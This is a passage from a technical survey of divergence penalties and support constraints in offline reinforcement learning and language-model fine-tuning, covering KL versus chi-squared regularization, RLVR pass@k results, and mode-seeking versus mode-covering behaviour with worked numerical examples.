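**π(a|s) ∝ π_b(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β)**

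This is the reverse KL solution, with k = 1 on ACPO's scale, so LASER combines a support limit with what amounts to a density penalty. In one task, changing the noise distribution used to train the imitation model broke this equivalence but left the final success rate about the same. The exact KL form may therefore not matter much, at least for that task.

LASER had the best overall results on 40 OGBench settings, using one set of hyperparameters. Its success rate was at least 95% of the best method's in 34 of them, and it reached 100% in 13. It clearly improved on ReFORM, which has the same kind of support limit but no explicit entropy term. On the noisy data, LASER and ReFORM had the highest average success rates of all the methods tested.

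On one manipulation task, the best constraint strength again depended on the data. Values of β from 0.05 to 0.2 worked about equally well. Lowering β to about 0.03, which weakens the pull toward the data, hurt performance on clean data, but performance on noisy data remained competitive.

### Adapting the divergence to the dataset

Another option is to keep a divergence but change its shape to suit the data. *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets with Low Stochasticity* (Wang, Forbes and colleagues, 2026) focuses on logs that combine several skill levels or come from people who follow almost fixed rules. A strong constraint can keep the policy too close to the behavior of the weaker contributors, and Q-values are hard to estimate from a log with little variety.

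They show that ordinary Q-learning already implies a divergence. In their formulation, minimizing the squared Bellman error corresponds to a chi-squared penalty on the ratio of how often the policy reaches each state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the log. This ratio covers states as well as actions, unlike the divergences in BRAC. A different error function implies a different f-divergence, so they propose a flexible family that can penalize some ratios more strictly than others. In simulated locomotion, robot-arm and hand tasks, they report improvements in difficult settings where the base algorithms fail.

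They also found it hard to tell from a log which kind of constraint to use. Common measures of a log's returns and exploration had heavily overlapping values across logs with different numbers of contributors and amounts of randomness, even though the algorithms performed very differently on those logs.

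## Does the distinction carry over to language models?

The distinction carries over only if support is defined by a probability threshold, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. For language models, the main danger is usually inaccurate reward-model scores for unfamiliar answers, rather than value errors that spread from step to step.

### Learning dialogue from a fixed batch

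Chatbots trained offline are an early link between the two settings. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 earlier bots. Each action was a choice of the next word from a vocabulary of 20,000. Most of the reward came from signs of enjoyment in people's replies, such as positive sentiment, longer messages and laughter.

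With so many possible words, the batch showed almost none of the options in any given state. They therefore added a reverse KL penalty toward a dialogue model p that they had already trained on ordinary text. At each word, the policy collected

**reward/c + ln p(a|s) − ln π(a|s)**

where c acts as the penalty coefficient. The second term favors realistic language. The third rewards variety, since dialogue models tend to collapse into a few stock replies.

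The penalty kept the policy near p, a separately trained language model, as RLHF does with π_ref. This model was not an estimate of the behavior policy π_b, which was a mixture of dozens of bots. A variant that used an average of the models behind the batch as p, which is closer to π_b, scored about the same.

Ninety people chatted with the bots and rated them on five seven-point scales. The three bots trained with a KL penalty had average total ratings of 14.0 to 14.7, compared with 11.9 for the bot trained with plain Q-learning. The plain Q-learning bot had learned to ask a question in every turn and use all 30 words it was allowed. People reacted better to the KL-trained bots than to the pretrained model, but did not rate their quality higher.

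A third method scored only 10.6. It sampled words from p and took the one with the highest Q-value, which resembles a support constraint. But according to Jaques and colleagues, its Q-network had drifted so far from p that its values for ordinary language were unrealistic. The result is therefore weak evidence about support constraints in general.

### What changes in current fine-tuning

Those chatbots still learned by bootstrapping. Fine-tuning now usually treats a whole answer as one action and scores it at the end, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. It often uses no estimated value of a next state, so errors can't build up through backups. The BRAC team expected the choice between support and density constraints to matter more in the bandit setting.

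The reference model's probabilities are also known exactly. The probability of any answer is the product of its token probabilities, so training doesn't need the imitation networks that caused so much trouble in robotics.

Finally, the policy usually generates new answers during training. How much this helps depends on what scores them. If a program checks each answer to a math problem, wrong answers get low scores and the policy becomes less likely to produce them, much as a robot can correct its errors when it is able to practice. If a fixed reward model scores the answers, generating more of them doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

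### Every text is inside the support

A language model turns its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities with a *softmax*, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Exponentials are always positive, so every token gets some probability. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025, a different team from those behind BRAC and SPOT) points out that every finite text the generation rules permit therefore has some probability too. The strict support constraint excludes none of these texts. Some sampling settings give the least likely tokens zero probability during generation, but they don't change the model's underlying probabilities.

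A threshold is necessary, but it can't apply to single answers. One reasoning model that Wu and colleagues tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, had an average entropy of 0.44 nats per token and wrote answers averaging 10,422 tokens. The log-probability of a typical answer is then roughly

**−0.44 × 10,422 ≈ −4,586**

which is a probability of about 10^−1,992. Even a threshold of 10^−100 would rule out nearly everything the model normally writes.

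Wu and colleagues instead apply the threshold to groups of answers. A question counts as accessible if the total probability of its correct answers is above ε. A model can answer a question correctly half the time even though each correct answer is extremely unlikely. The number of samples determines how small an ε anyone can test. If the total probability is 1 in 8,192, a set of 8,192 samples has about a 63% chance of including a correct answer.

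Length also affects density constraints. If training raises the log-probability of every token in a 10,422-token answer by 0.01, the whole answer becomes about 10^45 times as likely.

### How reward errors grow

A reward model trained on the reference model's answers can have a small average error on them even if it is badly wrong about rare ones. The *coverage coefficient* measures how much this can matter for a new policy:

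**C(π) = E_π[π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)]**

Here x is the prompt and a is the answer. C equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence defined in the earlier table, so it is 1 for the reference model itself.

If the reward model's root-mean-square error is e on the reference model's answers, its average error on the policy's answers is at most e · √C(π). Suppose e is 0.1 and the policy always gives an answer that the reference model gives 1% of the time. Then C(π) is 100, and the average error could be as large as 1, which happens if the reward model is wrong only about that answer.

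A KL cap doesn't control C. In the earlier example, a cap of 0.5 nats let the policy raise a once-in-1,000 action to about 13%, which makes C about 17. Under the same cap, the policy can raise a once-in-a-million answer to about 5%, which makes C about 2,600. KL is the same in both cases, but the possible reward error is 12 times as large in the second.

### The case for a chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, conclude that KL is too weak to prevent over-optimization. Their argument depends on how quickly the penalty rises as the policy makes an answer more likely. The cost of raising the ratio u = π/π_ref a little further grows like ln u under KL, but like u itself under chi-squared. The policy keeps raising u until this cost cancels the answer's reward advantage. If rewards range from 0 to R_max, the largest possible ratios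 are

**KL: exp(R_max/β)**

**chi-squared mixed with KL: about 1 + R_max/β**

With R_max at 1 and β at 0.1, an answer can become up to 22,000 times as likely under KL, but only about 11 times as likely under the mixed penalty.

A limit on the ratio works like a soft version of the threshold in Π_ε. If no ratio can exceed 11, an answer with a reference probability of 0.1 can rise to 1, but one with a probability of 0.001 can't go above 0.011. The same limit applies to the total probability of any group of answers, so it remains meaningful when each answer is extremely unlikely.

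The algorithm, χPO, changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In DPO, the policy's implied reward for an answer is β · ln u. χPO replaces this with β · (u + ln u) and clips the difference between the two answers' implied rewards. It still needs the logarithm because a chi-squared penalty alone can push a probability to exactly zero, which leaves the implied reward undefined.

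Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four answers. The reference model gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, with probability 1/2. Two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of labeled pairs. The fourth answer has the remaining probability and is worth 0.

When n is 1,000, the chance that neither rare answer appears in the data is about 14%. The learner then can't tell which one is good and may guess wrong. If it does, at a β of 0.05, the KL policy gives the worthless rare answer about 96% of the time, while the policy trained with the mixed penalty gives it about 0.5% of the time.

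Using the same β for both penalties unfairly disadvantages KL, as it did in the comparison with MMD. With the best β for KL in this example, about 0.145, the policy loses only about 0.03 compared with always giving the safe answer. The mixed penalty at β = 0.05 still does better, losing about 0.003. In a more elaborate example in the paper's appendix, DPO fails at every β.

### What the guarantee assumes

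The main theorem compares χPO's policy with any other policy π*. For a suitable β, the shortfall in true reward is at most a constant times

**V_max · e^(2R_max) · √(C(π*) · ln(|Π|/δ) / n)**

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and V_max limits the difference between the rewards that a candidate implies for two answers. The important part is C(π*). The data need to cover only the policy that χPO is competing with. For DPO, the requirement depends on the worst-covered policy in the whole class, because training might drift toward that one.

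The theorem assumes that both answers in each pair come from π_ref and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring an answer depends on the difference in reward. It also assumes that the candidate policies include the exact optimum under the mixed penalty. The factor e^(2R_max) is 7.4 when R_max is 1 and about 22,000 when R_max is 5. The best β depends on C(π*), which is not known in advance, and with a default β the bound grows in proportion to C(π*) instead of its square root.

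Answer length matters here too. If π* always gives one particular long answer, C(π*) is 1 divided by that answer's probability, or about 10^1,992 in the earlier calculation, and the guarantee is worthless. The guarantee is more useful when π* spreads its probability over many answers. For example, best-of-16 sampling never makes an answer more than 16 times as likely as it was, so its C is at most 16 however long the answers are.

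### When new labels arrive during training

χPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons. If people keep labeling new answers, the policy can explore and fill the gaps in coverage. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* proves bounds for two ways of choosing which answers to label.

The first is *optimistic sampling*, which adds a bonus to the estimated reward of uncertain answers. Its total shortfall over T rounds grows only as log T, but calculating the bonus requires solving a difficult optimization problem in every round. The second, *derivative-based sampling*, avoids that optimization by favoring answers whose probability would change most if the reward estimate were slightly wrong. For large T, the shortfall of its final policy is proportional to 1/T.

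Both results assume Bradley–Terry preferences and a finite set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. They also require a reference model that gives every answer nonzero probability, as a softmax does, and a divergence that keeps the optimal policy's probabilities above zero. Both directions of KL, Jensen–Shannon and the chi-squared–KL mixture meet this last condition, but pure chi-squared and total variation don't.

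The choice of divergence affects the constants in these bounds because it determines how sensitive the policy is to reward errors. For an answer with ratio u, this sensitivity is 1/(u · f″(u)). Under reverse KL, it is 1 at every ratio. Under forward KL, it is u, so an answer that the policy has made 20 times as likely has a sensitivity of 20. Under the mixture, it is 1/(1 + 2u), or about 0.02 for the same answer.

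However, the bound for optimistic sampling uses the most sensitive answer. For the mixture, that is an answer the policy has made very unlikely, where the sensitivity is close to 1, so the proven advantage over reverse KL may be small. The shortfall also includes the penalty, so a smaller shortfall means the policy gets closer to the best value of its own objective, not necessarily that it earns a higher true reward.

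In a simulation with ten possible actions, the mixture had a smaller shortfall than reverse KL. Derivative-based sampling beat optimistic sampling, but simply sampling from the current policy was also competitive, because a regularized policy is random enough to explore a little.

### Does training stay within what the base model can sample?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the known solution or running tests on code. This removes most of the reward error, which was the main reason for a penalty. Researchers disagree about whether the policy can then go beyond the *base model*, the model that training started from.

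Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. The trained models solved more problems with one sample, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of math problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

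The curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and after training it always solves the first and never the second. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 50%, but pass@50 falls from 99.5% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they tested this on only two problems. They concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions easier to sample without adding new ones. They acknowledged that with an astronomically large k, even sampling random tokens would produce a correct solution, but argued that the base models succeed at realistic values such as 128 or 1,024.

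A KL penalty does not explain why the trained models stay so close to their base models. Yue and colleagues left it out of their controlled experiments, and pass@256 still fell during training. Adding a weak penalty (β = 0.001) left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. A more likely cause is that RLVR can reinforce a correct answer only after the policy has produced one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly argues that without outside exploration, RLVR mainly reweights what the model already samples.

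Training on solutions from another source avoids this limit. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same data in two ways. On Minerva, pass@256 rose from 63% to 67% with supervised training and fell to 55% with RLVR.

They also counted individual questions, using up to 8,192 samples for each. The model from ProRL, a project that argued longer RLVR training expands what a model can solve, gained 36 questions and lost 163. In mathematics, it gained 5 and lost 56. Rare successes come and go by chance, but chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses. Losses also exceeded gains overall for every other model tested, though the margin was often small. However, the ProRL model kept a lead on a few puzzle tasks at every number of samples shown, so the limit is not absolute.

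### The replies

One objection to the metric is that a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, which becomes more likely with hundreds of attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the written reasoning to be correct, and argues that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning. But lucky guesses can't explain everything, because the curves also cross on coding problems, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

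*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) questions the contrast between reweighting and new ability. In a problem with many steps, the chances of getting each one right multiply. If a model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. Raising the success rate on each step to 90% raises the overall rate to 12%. The solution was always in the strict support, but training has raised its probability above any practical threshold.

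*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct experimental answer. RLVR often samples eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate pass@256 is almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the policy on fewer solutions.

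In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters was trained on about 7,500 math problems with no KL penalty. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the model was trained only on problems for which none of its eight sampled answers was correct, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

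Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts also became solvable during ordinary training, although more went from solvable to unsolved. This is weaker evidence, because some of the apparent gains could come from sampling again. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 28% chance of yielding no correct answer in 256 samples.

Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a method called BBG, which gives most weight to problems with no observed success and skips those the model already solves often. The table compares it with REINFORCE, a standard form of RLVR.

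| Benchmark | Base, pass@1 | BBG, pass@1 | Base, pass@256 | REINFORCE, pass@256 | BBG, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

BBG prevented the losses, but its only large gain over the base model at 256 samples was on AIME 2025, where 10 points is three problems out of 30. The results show that RLVR doesn't have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but they are weaker evidence that RLVR can greatly widen that range. They also come from one training set and models of similar size.

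*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (October 2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k, and bounds how many times the pass@k curves of the base and trained models can cross. If training raises the success rate on every problem, pass@k rises at every k, so it can fall below the base model's only if some problems become harder for the policy. BBG mostly avoids the loss in pass@k but gives up some single-sample accuracy. On OlympiadBench, its pass@1 was 37.1%, against 39.6% for GRPO, another common RLVR algorithm.

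## Why is reverse KL called mode-seeking and forward KL mode-covering?

The names describe what happens when a model is too simple to fit a target distribution exactly. This setting has no reward or reference model, only a fixed target p and a model π chosen from some family. The target replaces the earlier policy in both formulas, so forward KL is KL(p‖π) and reverse KL is KL(π‖p). A *mode* is a peak of the target.

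### One Gaussian and two peaks

Suppose the target is an equal mixture of two Gaussians, centered at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The model is a single Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, so it can't have two peaks.

Minimizing forward KL means maximizing the average of ln π over samples from the target, because the rest of the formula doesn't depend on the model. For a Gaussian, this amounts to minimizing

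**ln s + E_p[(x − m)²] / (2s²)**

The best m is the target's mean, 0, and the best s² is the target's variance, 10. The spread within each peak contributes 1 to that variance, and the peaks' distance from the mean contributes 9. The fitted Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 3.16 and puts 25% of its probability between −1 and +1, where the target has only 2%.

Under reverse KL, the best fit almost exactly matches one of the two peaks. The table gives both divergences, in nats, for three possible fits.

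| Fitted Gaussian | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 3.16 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 2.74 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 8.31 | 0.69 |

Forward KL averages ln(p/π) over samples from the target p. Half of those samples come from the peak at −3, where the one-peak fit's density is about 33 million times lower than the target's. The logarithm of that ratio is about 17, so this half contributes about 8.5, which is close to the total of 8.31.

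Reverse KL adds up π · ln(π/p), so the peak that the one-peak fit misses adds almost nothing, because π is almost zero there. Around +3, that fit has twice the target's density, so its reverse KL is about ln 2, or 0.69. The wide fits have a higher reverse KL because they put samples in the gap between the peaks. At 0, the widest fit has 28 times the target's density.

A model that copies part of a target distribution and drops the rest has a reverse KL of −ln w, where w is the share of the target's probability that it keeps. If the model drops a peak that holds 1% of the probability, the reverse KL is about 0.01 nats, but the forward KL is infinite.

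However, minimizing reverse KL doesn't always produce a fit to just one peak. If the peaks are at −2 and +2 instead, the best fit has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 2.05, so it covers both. With the peaks at −3 and +3, the fit in the middle row of the table is a local minimum, so gradient descent that starts nearby will settle there even though a fit to one peak has a lower reverse KL.

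### When the model can match the target

If the model could be a mixture of two Gaussians, the best fit under either direction would be the target itself, since both divergences are zero when the two distributions match. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about f-divergences in general. The choice of divergence affects the result only if the model can't match the target or if training stops before it does.

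Language models are far more flexible than a Gaussian, but they can still fail to match a target distribution exactly. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, cites proofs that even for some simple pass-or-fail checks, no model that writes one token at a time can exactly reproduce the starting model's distribution over the texts that pass.

### Training toward an explicit target

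To test the intuition on language models, researchers need a target that they can write down. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, build one from the reference model. If every text must meet a requirement, such as containing a certain word, the target is

**p(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · b(x)**

where b(x) is 1 if the text meets the requirement and 0 otherwise. Among all distributions that always meet it, this is the one with the smallest KL(p‖π_ref). For a statistical requirement, such as half of all biographies being about women, an exponential weight replaces b(x).

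Anyone can score a text under this formula, up to a constant, but nobody can sample from it directly. *Distributional policy gradients* get around this as follows:

1. Draw texts from a model that is easy to sample, at first the reference model.
2. Weight each text by its target probability divided by its probability under the sampling model. Texts that break the requirement get a weight of zero.
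3. Raise the policy's log-probability of each text in proportion to its weight.
4. When the policy gets closer to the target than the sampling model is, use the policy to draw the next texts.

On average, the weights make the samples count as if they came from p, so the third step reduces forward KL.

Khalifa and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with 17 requirements: nine single words, four word lists and four classifiers. They compared it with methods that maximize a reward, including the KL-penalized training of Ziegler and colleagues. They measured diversity by the overlap between samples and the repetition within each one. The KL-penalized method met the requirements slightly more often, but it was much less stable and its output was less diverse.

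With a classifier for "very positive" text, 4,418 of 10,000 samples from the KL-penalized policy were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism, and another 3,560 were copies of a second sentence. The examples shown for distributional policy gradients each appeared once.

But that policy didn't fully reach its target. When the target was for 50% of biographies to be about women, the share rose from 7% to about 37%. The KL-penalized method also has a different target and training algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of KL direction.

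### A pseudo-reward for each divergence

Go and colleagues removed this confound by making the divergence a setting. Their method, f-DPG, rests on a formula for the gradient of any f-divergence from a target:

**∇D_f(π‖p) = E_π[f′(π/p) · ∇ln π]**

This looks like ordinary reinforcement learning with −f′(π/p) as the reward. Go and colleagues call that quantity a *pseudo-reward*. It depends on the ratio of the policy's probability for a text to the target's, so it changes as the policy changes.

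Adding a constant to every pseudo-reward leaves the average gradient the same. The table therefore shifts each one to zero at the point where policy and target agree. (The Jensen–Shannon version here lacks the factor of one half.)

| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | Text 100 times too rare | Text 100 times too common | Text the target excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | p/π − 1 | 99 | −0.99 | −1 |
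| Reverse KL | ln(p/π) | 4.6 | −4.6 | −∞ |
| Jensen–Shannon | ln((1 + p/π)/2) | 3.9 | −0.68 | −0.69 |
| Total variation | +½ if p > π, −½ if p < π | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Forward KL gives a very large reward for good texts that the policy rarely produces and only a small penalty for texts it shouldn't produce. Reverse KL penalizes unwanted texts without limit, so the policy quickly learns to avoid them and may stop producing some good texts too.

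The large rewards under forward KL are also rare, which makes training noisy. If the target gives a text probability 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.005, its reward is 99. But a batch of 100 samples from the policy has a 61% chance of not containing that text.

### The trade-off between alignment and diversity

Go and colleagues ran experiments on 13 tasks, mostly with the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters). The tasks included positive sentiment, required words, gender balance in biographies, factually consistent summaries and code that compiles. They measured alignment by how well the outputs showed the desired feature, such as the average sentiment score or the share of texts with the required word, and measured diversity mainly by entropy per token.

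In the sentiment task, training with each of the four divergences had the same target, the reference model's probability times the classifier's score to the tenth power. A text scored at 0.9 therefore gets 357 times the extra weight of a text scored at 0.5. Training with reverse KL gave the highest sentiment score but low entropy, and it failed to reduce the other three divergences. Training with any of the other three reduced all four, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

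Reverse KL generally gave high alignment and low diversity across tasks, while forward KL gave low alignment and high diversity. Jensen–Shannon was in between, and no other divergence beat it on both measures in any experiment. The order stayed the same as the model grew to 1.5 billion parameters.

Some results don't fit the simple account. On tasks that required including a particular word, forward KL training did worse than the others, even when measured by forward KL. Its noisy pseudo-rewards probably explain this, although a larger batch reduced the noise without closing the gap. On the same tasks, reverse KL lowered the entropy, but the generated sentences weren't significantly less diverse, so low entropy doesn't always mean a narrow range of outputs.

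### Targets that contain only correct answers

For reasoning problems, the natural requirement is a correct answer. The *filtered target* gives wrong answers probability zero and keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for the correct ones. If the reference model gives two correct solutions probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, the filtered target makes the first twice as likely as the second.

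Reverse KL doesn't work with this target, because a softmax policy gives every wrong answer some probability and the target gives it none. As Dymetman explains, every such policy has an infinite reverse KL, whether it is wrong 90% of the time or once in a million attempts, so reverse KL can't be used to rank them. Forward KL avoids this problem because it averages only over correct answers.

Training with a reward and a reverse KL penalty avoids the infinite divergence because its target is a softened distribution, which multiplies the reference model's probability of each correct answer by e^(1/β) and then renormalizes. If the reference model is right 10% of the time and β is 0.1, the softened target is wrong only about 0.04% of the time. It is almost the same distribution as the filtered target, but reverse KL to it is finite because wrong answers keep some probability.

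Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, approach reverse KL from the other side. They keep the filtered target and use *α-divergences*, a part of the f-divergence family that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. The pseudo-reward is

**[(p/π)^(1−α) − 1] / (1 − α)**

Suppose the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, and only the second is wrong, so the target is 0.5, 0 and 0.5. Before reaching the target, one policy might still match the reference model and be wrong 34% of the time. Another might give the answers probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which makes it wrong only 10% of the time but favors one correct answer over the other.

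| α | Unchanged policy | Lopsided policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (forward KL) | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 | 34.1 | 10.3 |

Under forward KL, the policy that is wrong a third of the time is closer to the target. Under a divergence close to reverse KL, avoiding the wrong answer matters far more than balancing probability among the correct ones.

In practice, Kruszewski and colleagues drop the factor 1/(1 − α) from the reward. With α at 0.999, a correct answer that is 100 times too rare receives a reward of about 0.005, and any wrong answer receives −1. The reward therefore depends almost entirely on correctness and gives almost no incentive to recover neglected solutions.

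### Results on formal proofs

A 7-billion-parameter model was trained to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, and tested on 200 theorems. The table includes GRPO without a KL penalty and GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs. The last column gives diversity, measured by the entropy of the lemmas the proofs use.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Lemma entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
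| None (starting model) | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
| α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 3.90 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 3.47 |
| α = 0.995 | 72.0 | 82.5 | 2.59 |
| GRPO | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 | 3.23 |

Raising α improved single-sample accuracy but reduced diversity, as the theory predicts. At 256 samples, the policy with α = 0.25 solved 15 more theorems than GRPO (7.5 percentage points), but only four more than the starting model.

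A bonus for unlikely proofs (last row) achieves a similar compromise without changing the divergence. It gave about the same accuracy as α = 0.9, though with less varied lemmas.

The low-α runs were also inexact, because Kruszewski and colleagues capped the pseudo-reward at 10 after training without a cap became unstable. At α = 0, a proof 1,000 times too rare therefore gets no more reward than one 11 times too rare. They acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from one task and one starting model.

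### Does the model or the optimizer cause the collapse?

Kruszewski and colleagues leave open whether low α helps because it changes the best policy the model can represent or because it changes the path training takes. They suggest testing this by starting with a low α and raising it gradually.

Dymetman separates these causes in an example small enough to calculate exactly. The model writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if the first and last tokens match. The starting model is correct about 35% of the time. In the restricted version, the policy's last token can depend only on the middle one, so the policy can't reproduce the filtered target.

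Dymetman trained this policy on the reward with a reverse KL penalty, at different values of β. With β at 0.2, 97% of the policy's probability was on the sequences 000, 111 and 222. With β at 0.1, 97% was on 000 alone. At the smallest values of β, the policy's entropy fell to about 0.04 nats, compared with 2.0 for the filtered target.

The best restricted policy under forward KL stayed much closer to that target, with a forward KL of 1.0 nats instead of 6.3. But covering the target here meant giving up nearly all the improvement in accuracy. The policy was correct only 39% of the time, barely more often than the starting model.

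Dymetman attributes the collapse mainly to the restricted model, but the restriction can't explain the last step from three sequences to one. The restricted policy can produce 000, 111 and 222 in any proportions by copying each token from the one before. Every output of such a mixture is correct, as with 000 alone. The mixture that keeps the starting model's relative probabilities also has a smaller reverse KL from the starting model than 000 alone, so it scores higher on the training objective, but gradient ascent failed to find it.

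Results with an unrestricted policy support this reading. The policy could match the filtered target, but training with a small β still collapsed. Starting from a solution found with a moderate β largely prevented the collapse.

Go and colleagues saw a milder loss of modes when they gave the policy and the target the same architecture. Under reverse KL, entropy dropped sharply at first, but the policy later recovered and covered the rest of the target. A model that can represent every mode may therefore still lose some if training ends early or gets stuck.

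### Matching a group of sampled answers

Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO) is meant to get the benefits of forward KL without sampling from the target. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) draw eight answers per problem from the policy and compute two shares for each answer. The target share is proportional to exp(15 · reward), so an answer with 0.1 more reward gets 4.5 times the share. The policy's share is proportional to the exponential of the answer's average log-probability per token. DMPO adds the mean squared difference between the two shares to GRPO's loss.

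They present this as an approximation of forward KL, but it lacks the unbounded penalty that makes forward KL mode-covering. If eight answers have equal rewards and the policy's share of one falls to zero, forward KL over the group becomes infinite, while the mean squared difference rises only to about 0.002. An answer that the policy never samples isn't in the group, so nothing raises its probability again.

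Averaging over tokens also hides large differences in probability. If two 400-token answers differ by 0.01 in average log-probability, their shares differ by about 1%, even though one answer is 55 times as likely as the other.

DMPO outperformed GRPO when Li and colleagues tested them on optimization problems presented as images, such as finding a short route through many cities. They scored each valid solution against one from a conventional solver and counted invalid solutions as zero. DMPO averaged 43.1% and GRPO 38.4%. On a text-only set, the scores were 43.9% and 40.1%, and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 44.5%.

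With 16 attempts at each image problem, the quality score reached 58.3% for DMPO and 51.9% for GRPO, although both found a valid solution at least 96% of the time. This is indirect evidence that DMPO's attempts included a wider range of good solutions. But entropy during training was lower with DMPO than with GRPO, which Li and colleagues interpret as more confident reasoning.

The matching term also did little by itself. Without GRPO's loss, the score on the image problems was 38.5%, about the same as GRPO alone. A version using Jensen–Shannon divergence scored 38.6%.

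Li and colleagues attribute the collapse under GRPO to reverse KL. In their derivation, maximizing reward without an entropy bonus corresponds to minimizing reverse KL to a target that puts all its probability on the highest-reward answer. But if only one answer has the highest reward, that target has a single mode, and minimizing forward KL to it would lead to the same answer.

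## What changes when the divergence is a penalty on a reward?

When a divergence is a penalty on a reward, the reward, the reference model and β together determine the target, so the target is no longer the earlier policy. The names "mode-seeking" and "mode-covering" therefore don't automatically apply. In the two-peak example, by contrast, the target already existed and the model was too simple to match it.

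Writers often use the same names anyway, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) does. Similar reasoning lies behind f-DPO and the proposal in *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) to replace reverse KL. One way to check this reasoning is to solve each objective exactly.

### The best policy under each penalty

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the objective. Every answer in use must therefore offer the same marginal gain, written λ. For an answer with reward r, the gain is r − β · [ln(π/π_ref) + 1] under a reverse KL penalty, and r + β · π_ref/π under a forward KL penalty. Setting each expression equal to λ and solving for π gives

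**reverse KL: π = π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z**

**forward KL: π = β · π_ref / (λ − r)**

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 in the first formula, and λ does the same in the second. λ must be higher than every reward, and exactly one such value works. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive both formulas in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

Suppose a reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01. The first is wrong and earns 0, while the other two are correct and earn 1. With β at 0.1, reverse KL multiplies the weight of each correct answer by e^10, or about 22,000, which leaves the wrong answer with about 0.007% of the probability. Under forward KL, λ has to satisfy

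**0.06/λ + 0.04/(λ − 1) = 1**

so λ is about 1.042, and the wrong answer keeps 0.06/1.042, or 5.8%. The correct answers get 91.9% and 2.4%.

| β | Wrong answer, reverse KL | Wrong answer, forward KL | Odds between the two correct answers, either penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 39 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.00007 | 0.058 | 39 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 6 × 10^−44 | 0.0060 | 39 to 1 |
| 0.001 | about 10^−434 | 0.0006 | 39 to 1 |

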